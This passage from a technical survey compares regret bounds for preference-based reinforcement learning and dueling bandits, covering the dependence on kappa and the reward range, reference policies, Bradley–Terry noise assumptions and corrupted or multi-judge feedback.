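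Score regret counts both policies, so a suboptimal reference makes it grow linearly with the number of rounds. If the reference falls short of the best policy by 0.4, it adds 2,000 to the regret over 10,000 rounds, even if the learner's own policy is perfect. A guarantee for this rule therefore has to count only the learner's policy, which is reasonable if the reference trajectories come from a stored collection and nobody has to run the reference policy again. Comparisons with a weak reference also provide little information, since a good policy wins almost every time.

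### Preference-Based Reward Repair

Preference-Based Reward Repair, the method of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues for correcting a hand-written reward, uses a reference policy only while it remains informative. The learner compares the reference with the best policy for the current reward, and falls back on the most uncertain pair if either policy leaves $\Pi_t$ or their uncertainty is not within the factor $C_1$ of the largest. For $C_1 \ge 1$, under the assumptions of Pacchiano and colleagues' Theorem 1, they state that with probability at least $1-\delta$

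$$R_T^{\text{scr}} \le C_1\big(4\kappa\beta_T(\delta) + 2\alpha\big)\sqrt{2Td\log\Big(1+\frac{TB}{\kappa d}\Big)}.$$

The factor $C_1$ arises, as in the earlier proof, from playing a pair that is only approximately the most uncertain. The formula has the same errors as the original theorem. With the corrections from the previous section, the right-hand side becomes $C_1$ times the bound derived there without the $\alpha$ term.

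The bound does not depend on the quality of the hand-written reward, so the theorem limits how much harm a bad one can do but does not prove that a good one helps. To show that a good one can help, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues construct an example with $n$ actions and noiseless preferences. The hand-written reward overrates one bad action and ranks the best action second. One comparison with the reference reveals the error, whereas choosing pairs at random takes $n/2$ comparisons on average.

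They also give an example in which the method fails without the fallback. In a simplified version, there are three options, each with its own feature: a current favourite worth 0.8, a reference worth 0.5, and an untried option worth 1 that the hand-written reward scores too low. The judge usually prefers the favourite to the reference, which agrees with the current reward, so the learner keeps that reward. Without a fallback, it compares the same two options forever and loses 0.35 per round.

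The learner gains no information about the third option from these comparisons. If the data matrix starts at $4I$, after $n$ comparisons the squared uncertainty of the most uncertain pair is $1 + 0.375n$ times that of the pair being played. With $C_1 = 5$, the ratio reaches 25 after 64 comparisons, at which point the fallback makes the learner try the third option.

The test takes extra computation because the learner must compute $\Pi_t$ and find its most uncertain pair, a search that the other rules avoid. The version without a fallback also avoids this search, but Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove only that its learned policy, once it stops changing, is at least as good as the reference. Their proof assumes noiseless preferences.

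### The rules side by side

The table leaves out logarithmic factors and numerical constants. All bounds assume known dynamics except the one for noise on rewards and values, which has a higher power of $d$ partly because unknown dynamics make the problem harder. The $\kappa$ column depends on the confidence set each paper used as well as on the selection rule.

| Rule | Regret bound | Power of $d$ | Dependence on $\kappa$ | Computable at scale? |
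|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most uncertain pair (Pacchiano and colleagues) | $\kappa d\sqrt T$ | 1 | $\kappa$ | No |
| Posterior sampling, two draws (Novoseller and colleagues) | $\sqrt{dET}$, averaged over the prior, for one policy against a fixed opponent distribution | 1/2, but $E$ also grows with the environment | None (linear link) | Yes, if planning is feasible |
| Thompson sampling against the previous policy (Wu and Sun) | $\kappa d^{3/2}\sqrt T$, averaged over the prior | 3/2 | $\kappa$ | Only with an approximate posterior |
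| Noise on rewards and values (Wu and Sun) | $\gamma d^3H^{5/2}\sqrt T$ plus a very large fixed term | 3 | $\sqrt\kappa$; $\kappa^{3/2}$ in the fixed term | Polynomial time in linear Markov decision processes |
| Noise on rewards only (Schlaginhaufen and colleagues) | $\sqrt\kappa\,d^{3/2}\sqrt T$ | 3/2 | $\sqrt\kappa$ | Yes, given a good planner |
| The same with batches and experimental design (Schlaginhaufen and colleagues) | $\sqrt{(1+C)\kappa}\,d^{3/2}\sqrt T$ | 3/2 | $\sqrt\kappa$ | Yes, given a good planner |
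| Fixed reference policy | Linear in $T$ unless the reference is optimal | – | – | Yes, given a good planner |
| Reference pair with fallback (Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues) | $C_1\kappa d\sqrt T$ | 1 | $\kappa$ | No |

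## Checking the boundedness assumptions

Almost every bound so far depends on the assumed limits $B$ and $W$. These limits determine $\kappa$, which can make a correct bound useless.

### How fast κ grows

| Largest score difference, $2BW$ | Win rate at that difference | $\kappa$ | Rounds before $\kappa d\sqrt T$ beats the trivial bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 5.1 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 88% | 9.5 | 9,100 |
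| 5 | 99.3% | 150 | 360,000 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 22,000 | 1.9 billion |

The last column assumes 20 features and leaves out constants and logarithms. The trivial bound is $2BW\,T$, the most that any learner can lose.

When features add up over $H$ steps, $B$ can grow in proportion to $H$, so $\kappa$ can grow exponentially with $H$. If two trajectories can differ by at most one point per step, $\kappa$ is 22,000 for 10 steps, $4.9\times10^8$ for 20 steps and $5\times10^{21}$ for 50. The single factor of $H$ in the abstract by Pacchiano and colleagues can therefore greatly understate the effect of long episodes.

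Averaging the features over the steps instead of adding them does not help. It divides $B$ by $H$, but the Bradley–Terry model fixes the unit of the scores, so the weights must be $H$ times larger to give the same scores. The judge's consistency on the easiest comparison matters instead. If the judge picks the worse trajectory at least 1% of the time for every pair, no true score difference exceeds 4.6. A learner that knows this can exclude all weight vectors that imply larger differences, which keeps $\kappa$ near 100 for any $H$.

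Known limits on individual features and weights can lower $\kappa$ far more than in the earlier example with non-negative features. With 20 features between 0 and 1 and weights between $-1$ and 1, both $B$ and $W$ are $\sqrt{20}$, so $2BW = 40$ and $\kappa$ is about $2\times10^{17}$. But the rewards of any two trajectories can differ by at most 20, and computing $\kappa$ from that limit gives $4.9\times10^8$. This is almost 500 million times smaller, though still far too large.

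### What happens when W is wrong

The learner has to choose $W$ in advance. If the norm of $w^*$ exceeds $W$, the proof of the confidence set fails in two places. The slope bound $1/\kappa$ no longer applies at $w^*$, and $w^*$ lies outside the set of allowed vectors onto which the learner projects its estimate.

Suppose there is one feature with true weight 5, the learner assumes $W = 2$, and the judge keeps comparing two trajectories whose feature values differ by 1. The projected estimate settles at 2, and the confidence set shrinks around it. With $\lambda = 1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the set excludes the true weight after about 1,250 comparisons.

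The learner would still rank the trajectories correctly with one feature, but it may not with two. Let $w^* = (6, 1)$, and let policy P have average features $(1, 0)$ and policy Q $(0.8, 0.8)$, so P scores 6 and Q scores 5.6. If the past comparisons varied one feature at a time, and each feature equally often, the projection with $W = 2$ gives weights of about $(1.8, 0.8)$. The projection shrinks the large weight much more than the small one, so Q appears to lead by 0.3. Once the margin of error falls below 0.3, the learner discards P and then loses at least 0.4 in every round.

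If the unprojected estimate $\hat w_t$ stays well outside the allowed region as data accumulate, $W$ is probably too small. Separable data can also produce an estimate with a large norm, so this is weak evidence until the judge has chosen both ways in similar comparisons.

If $W$ is too large, the guarantee still holds but becomes very weak, and the learner explores for longer. In the running example with 20 features and 10,000 comparisons, raising $W$ from 1 to 5 increases the confidence set's radius from 300 to about 330,000. The algorithm uses this radius to decide when to discard a policy, so it would need roughly a million times as many comparisons to reject the same bad policy.

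Slope-weighted confidence sets are much less sensitive to $W$. For the same change in $W$, the radius in Zhang and colleagues' one-pass method rises from 125 to about 1,100. These figures somewhat overstate the method's advantage, because its weighted matrix grows slowly when most comparisons are lopsided. *Enjoying Non-linearity in Multinomial Logistic Bandits*, a 2025 paper on a related choice model, reports that Lee and Oh (2025) also removed the polynomial factors in $W$ from the regret bound for such problems.

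### How logistic bandits lost the factor κ

The theory of logistic bandits shows how to avoid multiplying the whole bound by $\kappa$. In a logistic bandit, the learner plays one option with features $x_t$ and receives a reward of 1 with probability $\sigma(\langle x_t, w^*\rangle)$ and 0 otherwise. Regret is the loss in success probability.

Early bounds were of order $\kappa d\sqrt T$. Their proofs used the largest slope of $\sigma$, $1/4$, to turn score errors into probability errors, and the smallest slope, $1/\kappa$, to bound the score errors. Faury and colleagues observe that these extremes occur at different points. Where $\sigma$ is flat, the learner estimates scores poorly, but a score error hardly changes the probability.

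To see the effect on the bound, let $s_t = \sigma'(\langle x_t, w^*\rangle)$ be the slope at the option played, and weight the data matrix by these slopes:

$$H_t = \lambda I + \sum_{\ell=1}^{t-1} s_\ell\, x_\ell x_\ell^\top.$$

The refined confidence set has a radius $\rho$ of order $\sqrt d$ in this norm, without a factor of $\kappa$. The score error is therefore at most $\rho\|x_t\|_{H_t^{-1}}$, and the error in probability is roughly $s_t$ times as large:

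$$s_t\,\rho\,\|x_t\|_{H_t^{-1}} = \rho\,\sqrt{s_t}\,\big\|\sqrt{s_t}\,x_t\big\|_{H_t^{-1}}.$$

The vectors $\sqrt{s_t}\,x_t$ are exactly the ones that $H_t$ sums, so the determinant lemma applies to them. Writing $L$ for its logarithm, Cauchy–Schwarz gives

$$\sum_{t=1}^T s_t\,\rho\,\|x_t\|_{H_t^{-1}} \le \rho\sqrt{\sum_{t=1}^T s_t}\,\sqrt{2dL}.$$

Since $s_t \le 1/4$, the right-hand side is of order $d\sqrt T$. The inequality is only approximate because it ignores the change in slope between the estimated and true scores. Faury and colleagues account for it with an additional term of order $\kappa d^2$, up to logarithms, which does not multiply $\sqrt T$.

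Abeille, Faury and Calauzènes (2021), in *Instance-Wise Minimax-Optimal Algorithms for Logistic Bandits*, improved the leading term further. A good learner eventually plays options close to the best one, so most of the $s_t$ are close to the slope at the best option, $1/\kappa_*$. The formula above then gives $d\sqrt{T/\kappa_*}$, and they proved a matching lower bound. A flat curve near the best option therefore lowers regret in the long run. If the best option succeeds 99.3% of the time, the leading term is about $0.08\,d\sqrt T$.

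The additional term comes from an earlier phase, in which the learner may still play options that almost always fail. Such plays incur large regret and provide very little information. Abeille and colleagues bound the regret from this phase by $\kappa d^2$ or by $d^2$ plus the number of such plays, whichever is smaller, so the bound can be far below $\kappa d^2$ when the set of options is favourable.

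In 2025, Zhang and colleagues obtained the leading rate $\sqrt{T/\kappa_*}$ with their one-pass estimator. Some variants of the problem still lack this improvement. For a finite number of options, *Logistic Bandits with $\tilde{O}(\sqrt{dT})$ Regret without Context Diversity Assumptions* (2026) proves a bound of order $\kappa\sqrt{dT} + \kappa^{2.5}d^{2.5}$, which has a lower power of $d$ in its leading term but still multiplies $\sqrt T$ by $\kappa$. For Thompson sampling, Perneczky, Abeille and Janz (2026), in *Variance-sensitive Thompson sampling for generalised linear bandits, revisited*, found flaws in two earlier proofs. Their repaired proof adds a warm-up phase whose length grows roughly in proportion to $\kappa$. It is unknown whether an algorithm whose updates take similarly little computation can avoid the warm-up.

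### Why duels need a different argument

These results do not transfer directly, because they measure regret in probabilities. Score regret lacks the helpful factor $s_t$. The same calculation in score units starts from

$$\rho\,\|x_t\|_{H_t^{-1}} = \frac{\rho}{\sqrt{s_t}}\,\big\|\sqrt{s_t}\,x_t\big\|_{H_t^{-1}},$$

and if all one knows is that $s_t \ge 1/\kappa$, the sum is of order $d\sqrt{\kappa T}$. This is the rate that Li and colleagues prove for duels with their one-pass estimator.

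But a duel has an advantage over a single play, because the relevant slope is the one at the score *difference* between the two options, and both options count towards the regret. Let $r_t$ be the round's regret, the average of the two options' gaps to the best option. The score difference is at most the sum of these gaps, $2r_t$. So when the regret is small, the slope is close to $1/4$, whatever $B$ and $W$ are.

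This is enough to remove $\kappa$ from the leading term. Suppose that each option produces a single trajectory and that the selection rule guarantees $r_t \le c\rho\|x_t\|_{H_t^{-1}}$ for some constant $c$. (The maximum-uncertainty rule would satisfy this with $H_t$ as its data matrix, though in practice the learner has to estimate the slopes.) The slope is $1/8$ when the score difference is 1.76, so split the rounds there:

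1. In rounds with a slope of at least $1/8$, the factor $1/\sqrt{s_t}$ is at most $\sqrt8$. The total regret in these rounds is at most $c\rho\sqrt{8T\cdot 2dL}$, which is of order $d\sqrt T$.
2. In all other rounds the score difference exceeds 1.76, so $r_t$ exceeds 0.88 and hence $r_t \le r_t^2/0.88$. Since $s_t\ge1/\kappa$, it follows that $r_t^2 \le c^2\rho^2\kappa\,\|\sqrt{s_t}\,x_t\|^2_{H_t^{-1}}$. By the determinant lemma, the total is of order $\kappa\rho^2d$, or $\kappa d^2$.

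The regret is therefore of order $d\sqrt T + \kappa d^2$, up to logarithms and powers of $BW$.

Two papers from September 2026 prove full theorems of this kind, for general classes of reward functions as well as linear ones. *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* introduces an algorithm called GINOP, which picks the pair with the largest sum of estimated scores plus a bonus for the uncertainty of their difference. An option paired with itself gets no bonus, so the learner avoids self-duels early on. For linear rewards, the regret is of order $d\sqrt T + \kappa d^3$. The leading term matches a lower bound of order $d\sqrt T$ by Li and colleagues (2024), a different group from the authors of the one-pass method. (The proof solves an inequality of the form $R \le a + b\sqrt R$ and states the solution as $R\le a+2b^2$. This is false for $a = 100$ and $b = 1$, but $2a+b^2$ works, so only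 a constant changes.)

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation*, allow the available options to change from round to round, as they do when each round brings a new prompt. Their learner plays the option with the highest estimated score against a challenger that has a high estimated score itself and an uncertain lead or deficit. For linear rewards with scores between $-b$ and $b$, they prove a bound of order

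$$d\sqrt{bT} + \frac{d^2b^2}{\sigma'(2b)^2}.$$

They credit Di and colleagues (2025) with an earlier result for the linear case, which had a worse dependence on $b$.

A leading term without $\kappa$ does not by itself make a bound useful, because the additional term can dominate for a very long time. The following table uses 20 features and a largest score difference of 10, again without constants and logarithms:

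| Bound | Rounds before it beats the trivial bound |
|---|---|
| $\kappa d\sqrt T$ | 1.9 billion |
| $d\sqrt{\kappa T}$ (Li and colleagues) | 88,000 |
| $2d\sqrt T + \kappa d^3$ (*On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits*) | 18 million |
| $d\sqrt{bT} + d^2b^2/\sigma'(2b)^2$ (Zhang, Li and colleagues) | 240 billion |

GINOP's bound drops below $d\sqrt{\kappa T}$ only after about 3.6 billion rounds. The algorithm does much better than its bound. In simulations with 10 features and 30 options, it had lower regret over 2,000 rounds than three older methods, including the bandit version of the maximum-uncertainty rule. The paper attributes the difference to the factor $\kappa$ in the older algorithms' exploration widths.

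The argument fails if the learner compares its policy with a weak reference. Even when the learner's option is optimal, a reference option 10 points worse keeps the slope at 0.000045. Zhang, Li and colleagues conclude that controlling the regret of both options is worthwhile even for someone who cares about only one, because it keeps the comparisons informative.

Random trajectories cause another difficulty, because neither 2026 theorem covers them. Both theorems concern options with fixed scores, but in reinforcement learning the judge compares two trajectories, and two near-optimal policies can produce trajectories with very different scores. Suppose the policy from the earlier example, which scores $+10$ with probability 0.2 and $-1$ otherwise, is optimal. Comparing two of its runs adds no regret. In 68% of these comparisons, both runs have the same features and the judge's choice provides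 no information. In the other 32%, the scores differ by 11 and the slope is 0.000017. Small regret therefore does not keep the slope near $1/4$. The theorems do apply directly when the environment and the policies are deterministic, since each policy then amounts to one option.

### Is exponential dependence on the reward range unavoidable?

In research on language models, the same issue concerns $R$, the largest possible difference between two responses' scores, which corresponds to $2BW$. Xie and colleagues (2024) proved bounds that grow exponentially with $R$ and conjectured that this might be unavoidable. *Avoiding $\exp(R_{max})$ scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm with a polynomial bound.

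They attribute the exponential to weak opponents. Suppose one response beats an opponent by 10 points and another beats it by 9. Their winning probabilities differ by only 0.00008, so the learner would need very many comparisons against this opponent to tell the two responses apart. If the leads were 1 point and 0 points, the probabilities would differ by 0.23.

The algorithm, SE-POPO, therefore upgrades the opponent in stages. Within a stage, the opponent is a fixed policy, and the learner searches for a policy that beats it nearly as often as the best policy would. Early on the best policy wins almost every time, so the learner can find one that wins, say, three comparisons in four, which means a lead of about one point. This policy becomes the next opponent. After about $R$ stages the opponent is good enough for differences in winning probability to reveal differences in score. Specifically,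 if a response leads the opponent by at most one point, its gap to the best response is at most $20R$ times the difference between their winning probabilities against that opponent. (The constant is generous. A direct calculation shows that 7 is enough when $R\ge1$.)

The resulting policy is within $\varepsilon$ of the best after a number of comparisons of order

$$\frac{d\,R^7\log|\mathcal R|}{\varepsilon^2},$$

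where $|\mathcal R|$ is the number of candidate reward functions. The seventh power is large. $R^7$ falls below $e^R$ only once $R$ exceeds about 21. At $R = 10$ it is ten million, compared with 22,000 for $\kappa$. The theorem also concerns the final policy and not the regret along the way, which can be high while the opponents are still weak.

The proof requires an assumption beyond Bradley–Terry, namely that preference probabilities are themselves linear in known features of the pair:

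$$\Pr(y \succ y' \mid x) = \langle \phi(x, y, y'), \theta\rangle.$$

This fits poorly with a linear reward, because $\sigma$ is not linear. Even with a single reward feature, the functions $\sigma(z), \sigma(2z), \sigma(3z), \ldots$ are linearly independent, so a class containing $M$ different weights generally needs $M$ pair features. The $d$ in this bound may therefore be much larger than the number of reward features. Chen and colleagues also extend the result to a more general complexity measure, but one would still have to show that this measure stays small for Bradley–Terry with linear rewards.

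Measuring loss by winning probability against an opponent does not by itself remove the exponential. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same measure for a different algorithm, whose confidence width still includes the inverse of the smallest slope, which is 150 when scores can differ by 5.

Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, asked whether the exponential came from earlier algorithms or only from the proofs about them. They constructed two examples in which the algorithms themselves perform badly. Both examples include a KL penalty of weight $\beta$, which discourages the policy from moving away from a reference policy.

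The first example has three actions with true rewards 1, 0 and 0. The learner draws both actions in each comparison from its current policy, as in the VPO algorithm. With probability $4/9$, the first comparison misses the good action. The learner is optimistic about how far an action's reward might exceed that of a fixed baseline policy. If the baseline usually picks the good action, which the learner has not yet tried, the most optimistic explanation gives the good action reward 0 and at least one of the others the maximum reward, $R$. The learner then picks the good action with probability at most about $e^{-R/\beta}$. Comparing the two bad actions cannot correct the mistake. With probability at least 0.16, the learner loses at least half a point of reward in every round from the second until round $e^{R/\beta}/2$. For $R = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, that is about 11,000 rounds.

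The second example draws one action from the reference policy instead, as the algorithms XPO and SELM in effect do. The actions are worth 0, $R$ and $R-2$, and the reference policy almost always picks the action worth 0. Both good actions beat it nearly every time, so the comparisons do not show which is better, and the learner splits its choices between them. When $\beta$ is small, the regret is about 1 per round. This can last for about $e^R/2$ rounds if the reference policy is sufficiently unlikely to pick either good action.

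These examples show that particular sampling rules can fail for exponentially long, but they do not show that every algorithm must. Li and Yan themselves give one that avoids the problem. It compares each new policy with the previous one and measures optimism relative to the current policy instead of a fixed baseline, so that its comparisons reduce the uncertainty that drives its choices. For $A$ actions and no KL penalty, its regret is of order

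$$\big(A^{3/2}R^{3/2} + A^2R\big)\sqrt T.$$

With 20 actions and $R = 10$, this bound is $6{,}800\sqrt T$, which is worse than the $3{,}000\sqrt T$ from $d\sqrt{\kappa T}$ with one feature per action. At $R = 20$, it is $16{,}000\sqrt T$, compared with $440{,}000\sqrt T$. The result does not assume linear preference probabilities, so for a finite set of actions it answers the conjecture of Xie and colleagues by showing that exponential dependence is avoidable. The proof does not cover prompts, and the bound grows with the number of actions, which for a language model is the number of possible responses.

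For linear rewards over a large set of options, the 2026 results show that the optimal regret without a KL penalty has a leading term of order $d\sqrt T$, with no exponential factor multiplying $\sqrt T$. The bounds in both papers still include an additive exponential term, and neither paper proves that it is necessary.

With a KL penalty, Li and Yan prove regret of order $T^{(\beta+1)/(\beta+2)}$, with polynomial dependence on $R$ and $A$, provided that the reference policy does not heavily favour responses that people clearly reject. They conjecture that removing the exponential factor unavoidably makes regret grow faster than $\sqrt T$. For $\beta = 0.02$, a typical value in practice, the exponent is 0.505, so their bound grows only slightly faster than $\sqrt T$. For $\beta = 1$, the exponent is 0.667. The conjecture remains open. Chen and colleagues do not contradict it, because their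 theorem requires $\beta$ to shrink faster than $1/\sqrt T$. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) and *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (2026) do not contradict it either, because their KL-penalised bounds keep an exponential factor.

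## Checking the preference-noise assumptions

The regret theorem needs more than limits on features and weights. It also assumes that the judge's answers are random in exactly the way the Bradley–Terry model prescribes. That model combines five assumptions, and the proof uses them at different points:

| Assumption | Where the proof uses it |
|---|---|
| One score, linear in the features | The best policy leads every rival, so it never drops out of $\Pi_t$ |
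| A known link function | The slope of $\sigma$ converts errors in predicted probabilities into errors in $w$ |
| A known noise level | $W$, and therefore $\kappa$, is in units of log-odds |
| Independent answers | The concentration inequality needs noise with mean zero given the past |
| One unchanging judge | The first-order condition compares the estimate with the same $w^*$ in every round |

The proof needs only a weak form of independence: once the pair is fixed, an answer must not depend on earlier answers. A judge who avoids picking the same side three times in a row would violate this.

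### Why the judge's mistakes are useful

If the judge never made mistakes, the comparisons would reveal only the order of the trajectories. How often the judge makes mistakes also reveals how far apart their scores are, as *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) shows for Bradley–Terry noise.

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) gives an example where noisy preferences reveal which action is best but noiseless ones don't. In a version with smaller numbers, a safe action always scores 0, and a risky one wins $r$ or loses 1 with equal probability. The risky action is better only if $r$ exceeds 1. A noiseless judge prefers winning to the safe outcome and the safe outcome to losing for every positive $r$, so comparing these three outcomes never shows whether $r$ exceeds 1. A Bradley–Terry judge prefers winning to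 the safe outcome 62% of the time if $r = 0.5$ and 88% of the time if $r = 2$, and a few dozen comparisons are enough to tell these rates apart.

In the original example, the loss is $-10$, so the learner has to find out whether $r$ exceeds 10. At a gap of 10, the judge makes one mistake in about 22,000 comparisons, and the learner would need millions of answers.

Noise matters less when trajectories combine outcomes. If an episode contained two gambles, a noiseless judge could compare one win and one loss with two safe results, and the answer would show whether $r$ exceeds 1. If feature differences cover every direction, noiseless answers determine the direction of $w^*$, which is enough to find the best policy.

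Reading distances from mistakes also requires the same noise level in every comparison. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) lets the judge's attention vary from pair to pair and adds a default, a tendency to favour one option regardless of its score. The log-odds of preferring option $i$ to option $j$ are then

$$\ell_{ij} = \beta_{ij}(v_i - v_j) + \eta_{ij},$$

where $v$ holds the scores, $\beta_{ij}$ is the attention and $\eta_{ij}$ the default. Any scores at all fit the data if the defaults are free. With no defaults, any scores in the right order fit. In the example, a win rate of 88% could mean $r = 2$ at normal attention or $r = 0.5$ at four times the attention. The risky action is right in one case and wrong in the other, and more answers to the same comparison would not help.

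### W is also an assumption about noise

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) writes the choice probability as $\sigma\big(\beta(s(\tau_1)-s(\tau_2))\big)$, where a larger noise parameter $\beta$ means a more consistent judge. Only the product $\beta w^*$ affects the answers, so doubling $w^*$ and halving $\beta$ leaves every probability unchanged. The bounds here set $\beta = 1$, so the length of $w^*$ also reflects the judge's consistency. Assuming a limit $W$ on that length therefore also limits how consistent the judge can be.

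(Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, write that the reward is "scale-free" because preferences depend only on reward differences. Differences remove an additive constant, not the scale.)

Because of this, bounds with a factor of $\kappa$ can get worse when the judge becomes more consistent. Suppose the judge picks the worse trajectory 12% of the time in the easiest comparison, so $2BW = 2$ and $\kappa = 9.5$. A judge with half the randomness has $2BW = 4$ and $\kappa = 57$. Each original point is now worth two units of log-odds, so in original points the bound $\kappa d\sqrt T$ roughly triples, from $9.5\,d\sqrt T$ to $28\,d\sqrt T$. The same change halves a leading term of $d\sqrt T$ without $\kappa$, as expected, because near-ties are easier to resolve when the judge is more consistent.

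### The linear link

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Human-in-the-loop*, avoid $\kappa$ by assuming that the preference probability is itself linear in known features of the pair, $\Pr(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \langle \psi(\tau_1,\tau_2), \theta\rangle$. The learner fits $\theta$ by least squares and doesn't have to divide by a slope, because an error in the probability is already in the units of the regret. With known dynamics, their upper bound is of order $d\sqrt T$ and matches their lower bound up to logarithms. Both bounds are on preference regret, which they define using the true win rate between sampled trajectories, without halving.

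Linearity also simplifies averaging over trajectories and judges. Suppose the probability of preferring one trajectory to another is one half plus a constant times the difference in their scores. Averaging over random trajectories then gives one half plus the same constant times the difference in expected scores, so the policy with the highest expected score wins most often. Under Bradley–Terry, by contrast, the better policy can lose most of its comparisons. With the linear form, if each answer comes from a randomly drawn judge, a group of judges with different weight vectors is also equivalent to one judge with the average weights.

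Using a linear link with one score per trajectory restricts the model of choice, because win-rate margins over 50% must add up. If A beats B 80% of the time and B beats C 80% of the time, A would have to beat C 110% of the time. Bradley–Terry multiplies the odds instead, so A beats C with odds of $4 \times 4 = 16$ to 1, or about 94% of the time. As with dueling posterior sampling, converting the bound to score regret also multiplies it by at least $4BW$. General pair features avoid the addition rule, but there may be many more of them than trajectory features.

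The result of Chen and colleagues also covers the logistic link, but the bound then depends on $\kappa$ again. Their complexity measure grows with the square of the ratio between the largest and smallest slopes. This ratio is $\kappa/4$, so the bound becomes $\tfrac{\kappa}{4}d\sqrt T$. The factor $\kappa/4$ is 2.4 at $BW = 1$ and about 5,500 at $BW = 5$.

### When some answers are wrong

Random disagreement does not count as error in these bounds. A judge who picks the worse trajectory 30% of the time is fine if the model predicts 30%. The trouble comes from deviations. Suppose the true probability of the $\ell$-th answer is $\sigma(\langle x_\ell, w^*\rangle) + b_\ell$. The noise term in the confidence-set proof then gains $\sum_\ell b_\ell x_\ell$. Since $V_t$ is at least $\sum_\ell x_\ell x_\ell^\top$ in every direction,

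$$\Big\|\sum_\ell b_\ell x_\ell\Big\|_{V_t^{-1}} \le \sqrt{\sum_\ell b_\ell^2},$$

and the radius has to grow from $2\kappa\beta_t$ to $2\kappa\big(\beta_t + \sqrt{\sum_\ell b_\ell^2}\big)$.

In the running example with 20 features, a deviation of 5 percentage points in every answer raises the bracket from 15.7 to 20.7 after 10,000 comparisons, which is tolerable. After a million comparisons, the same deviation raises the bracket from 21 to 71, and from there the regret bound grows in proportion to $T$. The learner also needs the size of the deviations in advance to make the set wide enough.

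The same inequality also applies when an adversary reverses $C$ answers. Each reversal changes one answer by 1, so the bracket grows by at most $\sqrt C$ and the regret bound grows by a term of order $\kappa\sqrt{dCT}$.

Di, He and Gu (2024), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback*, replace this with a term of order $\kappa dC$. Their adversary sees both the chosen pair and the true answer before deciding whether to reverse it. The learner protects itself by giving less weight to answers about unfamiliar directions, where one reversal can do the most damage. Leaving out $\kappa$ and logarithms, the argument is as follows:

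1. Comparison $\ell$ gets weight $\min\{1, \alpha/u_\ell\}$, where $u_\ell$ is the uncertainty norm of $x_\ell$ under the weighted data matrix. One reversed answer can then add at most $\alpha$ to the estimation error.
2. All $C$ reversals together add at most $\alpha C$. With $\alpha = \sqrt d/C$, this is $\sqrt d$, about the same as the ordinary noise, so the confidence set keeps its usual size.
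3. The learner loses information in the rounds with reduced weight. In those rounds the weight times $u_\ell^2$ equals $\alpha u_\ell$, and by the determinant lemma these terms add up to at most order $d$. The $u_\ell$ therefore add up to order $d/\alpha = \sqrt d\,C$.
4. Multiplying by the radius $\sqrt d$ gives an extra regret of order $dC$.

The full bound is of order $\kappa(d\sqrt T + dC)$, where $\kappa$ is the inverse of their $\kappa$, the smallest slope. The weights improve on the simple bound when the adversary reverses fewer than $T/d$ answers. With more reversals, neither bound is better than losing about a point in every round.

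Di and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound, using a link whose slope is $1/\kappa$ everywhere. For the logistic link, they remove $\kappa$ from the $\sqrt T$ term, but $\kappa$ still multiplies $C$ because the adversary can wait for lopsided comparisons, where reversing the preference misleads the learner most.

If the learner does not know $C$, it has to choose a tolerance $\bar C$. If the tolerance is high enough, the bound holds with $\bar C$ in place of $C$. Otherwise there is no guarantee. A tolerance of $\sqrt T$ does not change the rate, but it is 1% of the answers when $T$ is 10,000 and only 0.1% when $T$ is a million.

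Late answers cause a similar additive loss. *Robust Linear Dueling Bandits with Post-serving Context under Unknown Delays* (Oh, 2026) proves a bound of order $d(\sqrt T + C + D)$, where $D$ is the mean delay if delays are random and the square root of the total delay if an adversary chooses them. With an average delay of 100 rounds over 10,000 rounds, $D$ is 100 in the random case, equal to $\sqrt T$, and 1,000 in the adversarial case.

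With a short list of $K$ options and no features, the damage can be much smaller. In *Versatile Dueling Bandits* (2022), a total corruption of $C$ adds only $2C$ to a bound that otherwise grows as $\log T$. The result assumes only that one option beats every other, so the options don't need scores. But the algorithm must try each option, which makes it no use with trillions of policies.

### Several imperfect judges

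Shi and colleagues study $M$ sources that each answer every comparison. A source's probabilities may deviate from those of an ideal judge, but the deviations may add up to at most $\omega$ over all $T$ rounds. With known dynamics and linear rewards, the regret of their algorithm is of order

$$d\sqrt{T/M} + d\omega,$$

measured in the probability of beating a fixed reference policy. They also prove that no algorithm can guarantee less than the larger of $\sqrt{T/M}$ and $\omega$, up to logarithms. More judges reduce the cost of random noise but not the cost of shared errors. An algorithm that ignores the deviations can do far worse: in one of their constructions, its regret is of order $\omega\sqrt T$, or $T$ if that is smaller.

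With 20 features and 10,000 rounds, going from one source to four lowers the first term from 2,000 to 1,000. The second term reaches the maximum possible regret of 10,000 once the average deviation is $1/d$, or 5 percentage points.

Shi and colleagues' example of such sources is annotators who disagree about helpfulness or style. But an annotator with different lasting priorities deviates by roughly the same amount every time a similar pair comes up, so $\omega$ grows in proportion to $T$ and the bound becomes linear in $T$. A small $\omega$ suits errors that are rare or fade over time.

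Even the choice of link can exceed the budget. Thurstone's model, an older alternative to Bradley–Terry, uses the normal distribution function in place of $\sigma$. After rescaling, the two curves differ by at most 0.0095, and detecting a difference that small would take around 10,000 answers to a single comparison. If the difference were that large in every one of a million rounds, it would add up to 9,500, almost ten times $\sqrt T$. This worst case is less likely when the learner compares two good policies, because both links give 50% for a tie and the deviation shrinks as the policies get closer. The deviation does not shrink in this way when the learner compares its policy with a weak reference.

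### When no score fits

Take three judges who each follow Bradley–Terry exactly, but with different scores for three options:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Judge 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Judge 3 | 2 | 0 | 4 |

Each comparison goes to one of the three at random. A then beats B with probability

$$\tfrac13\big[\sigma(2) + \sigma(-4) + \sigma(2)\big] \approx 59\%.$$

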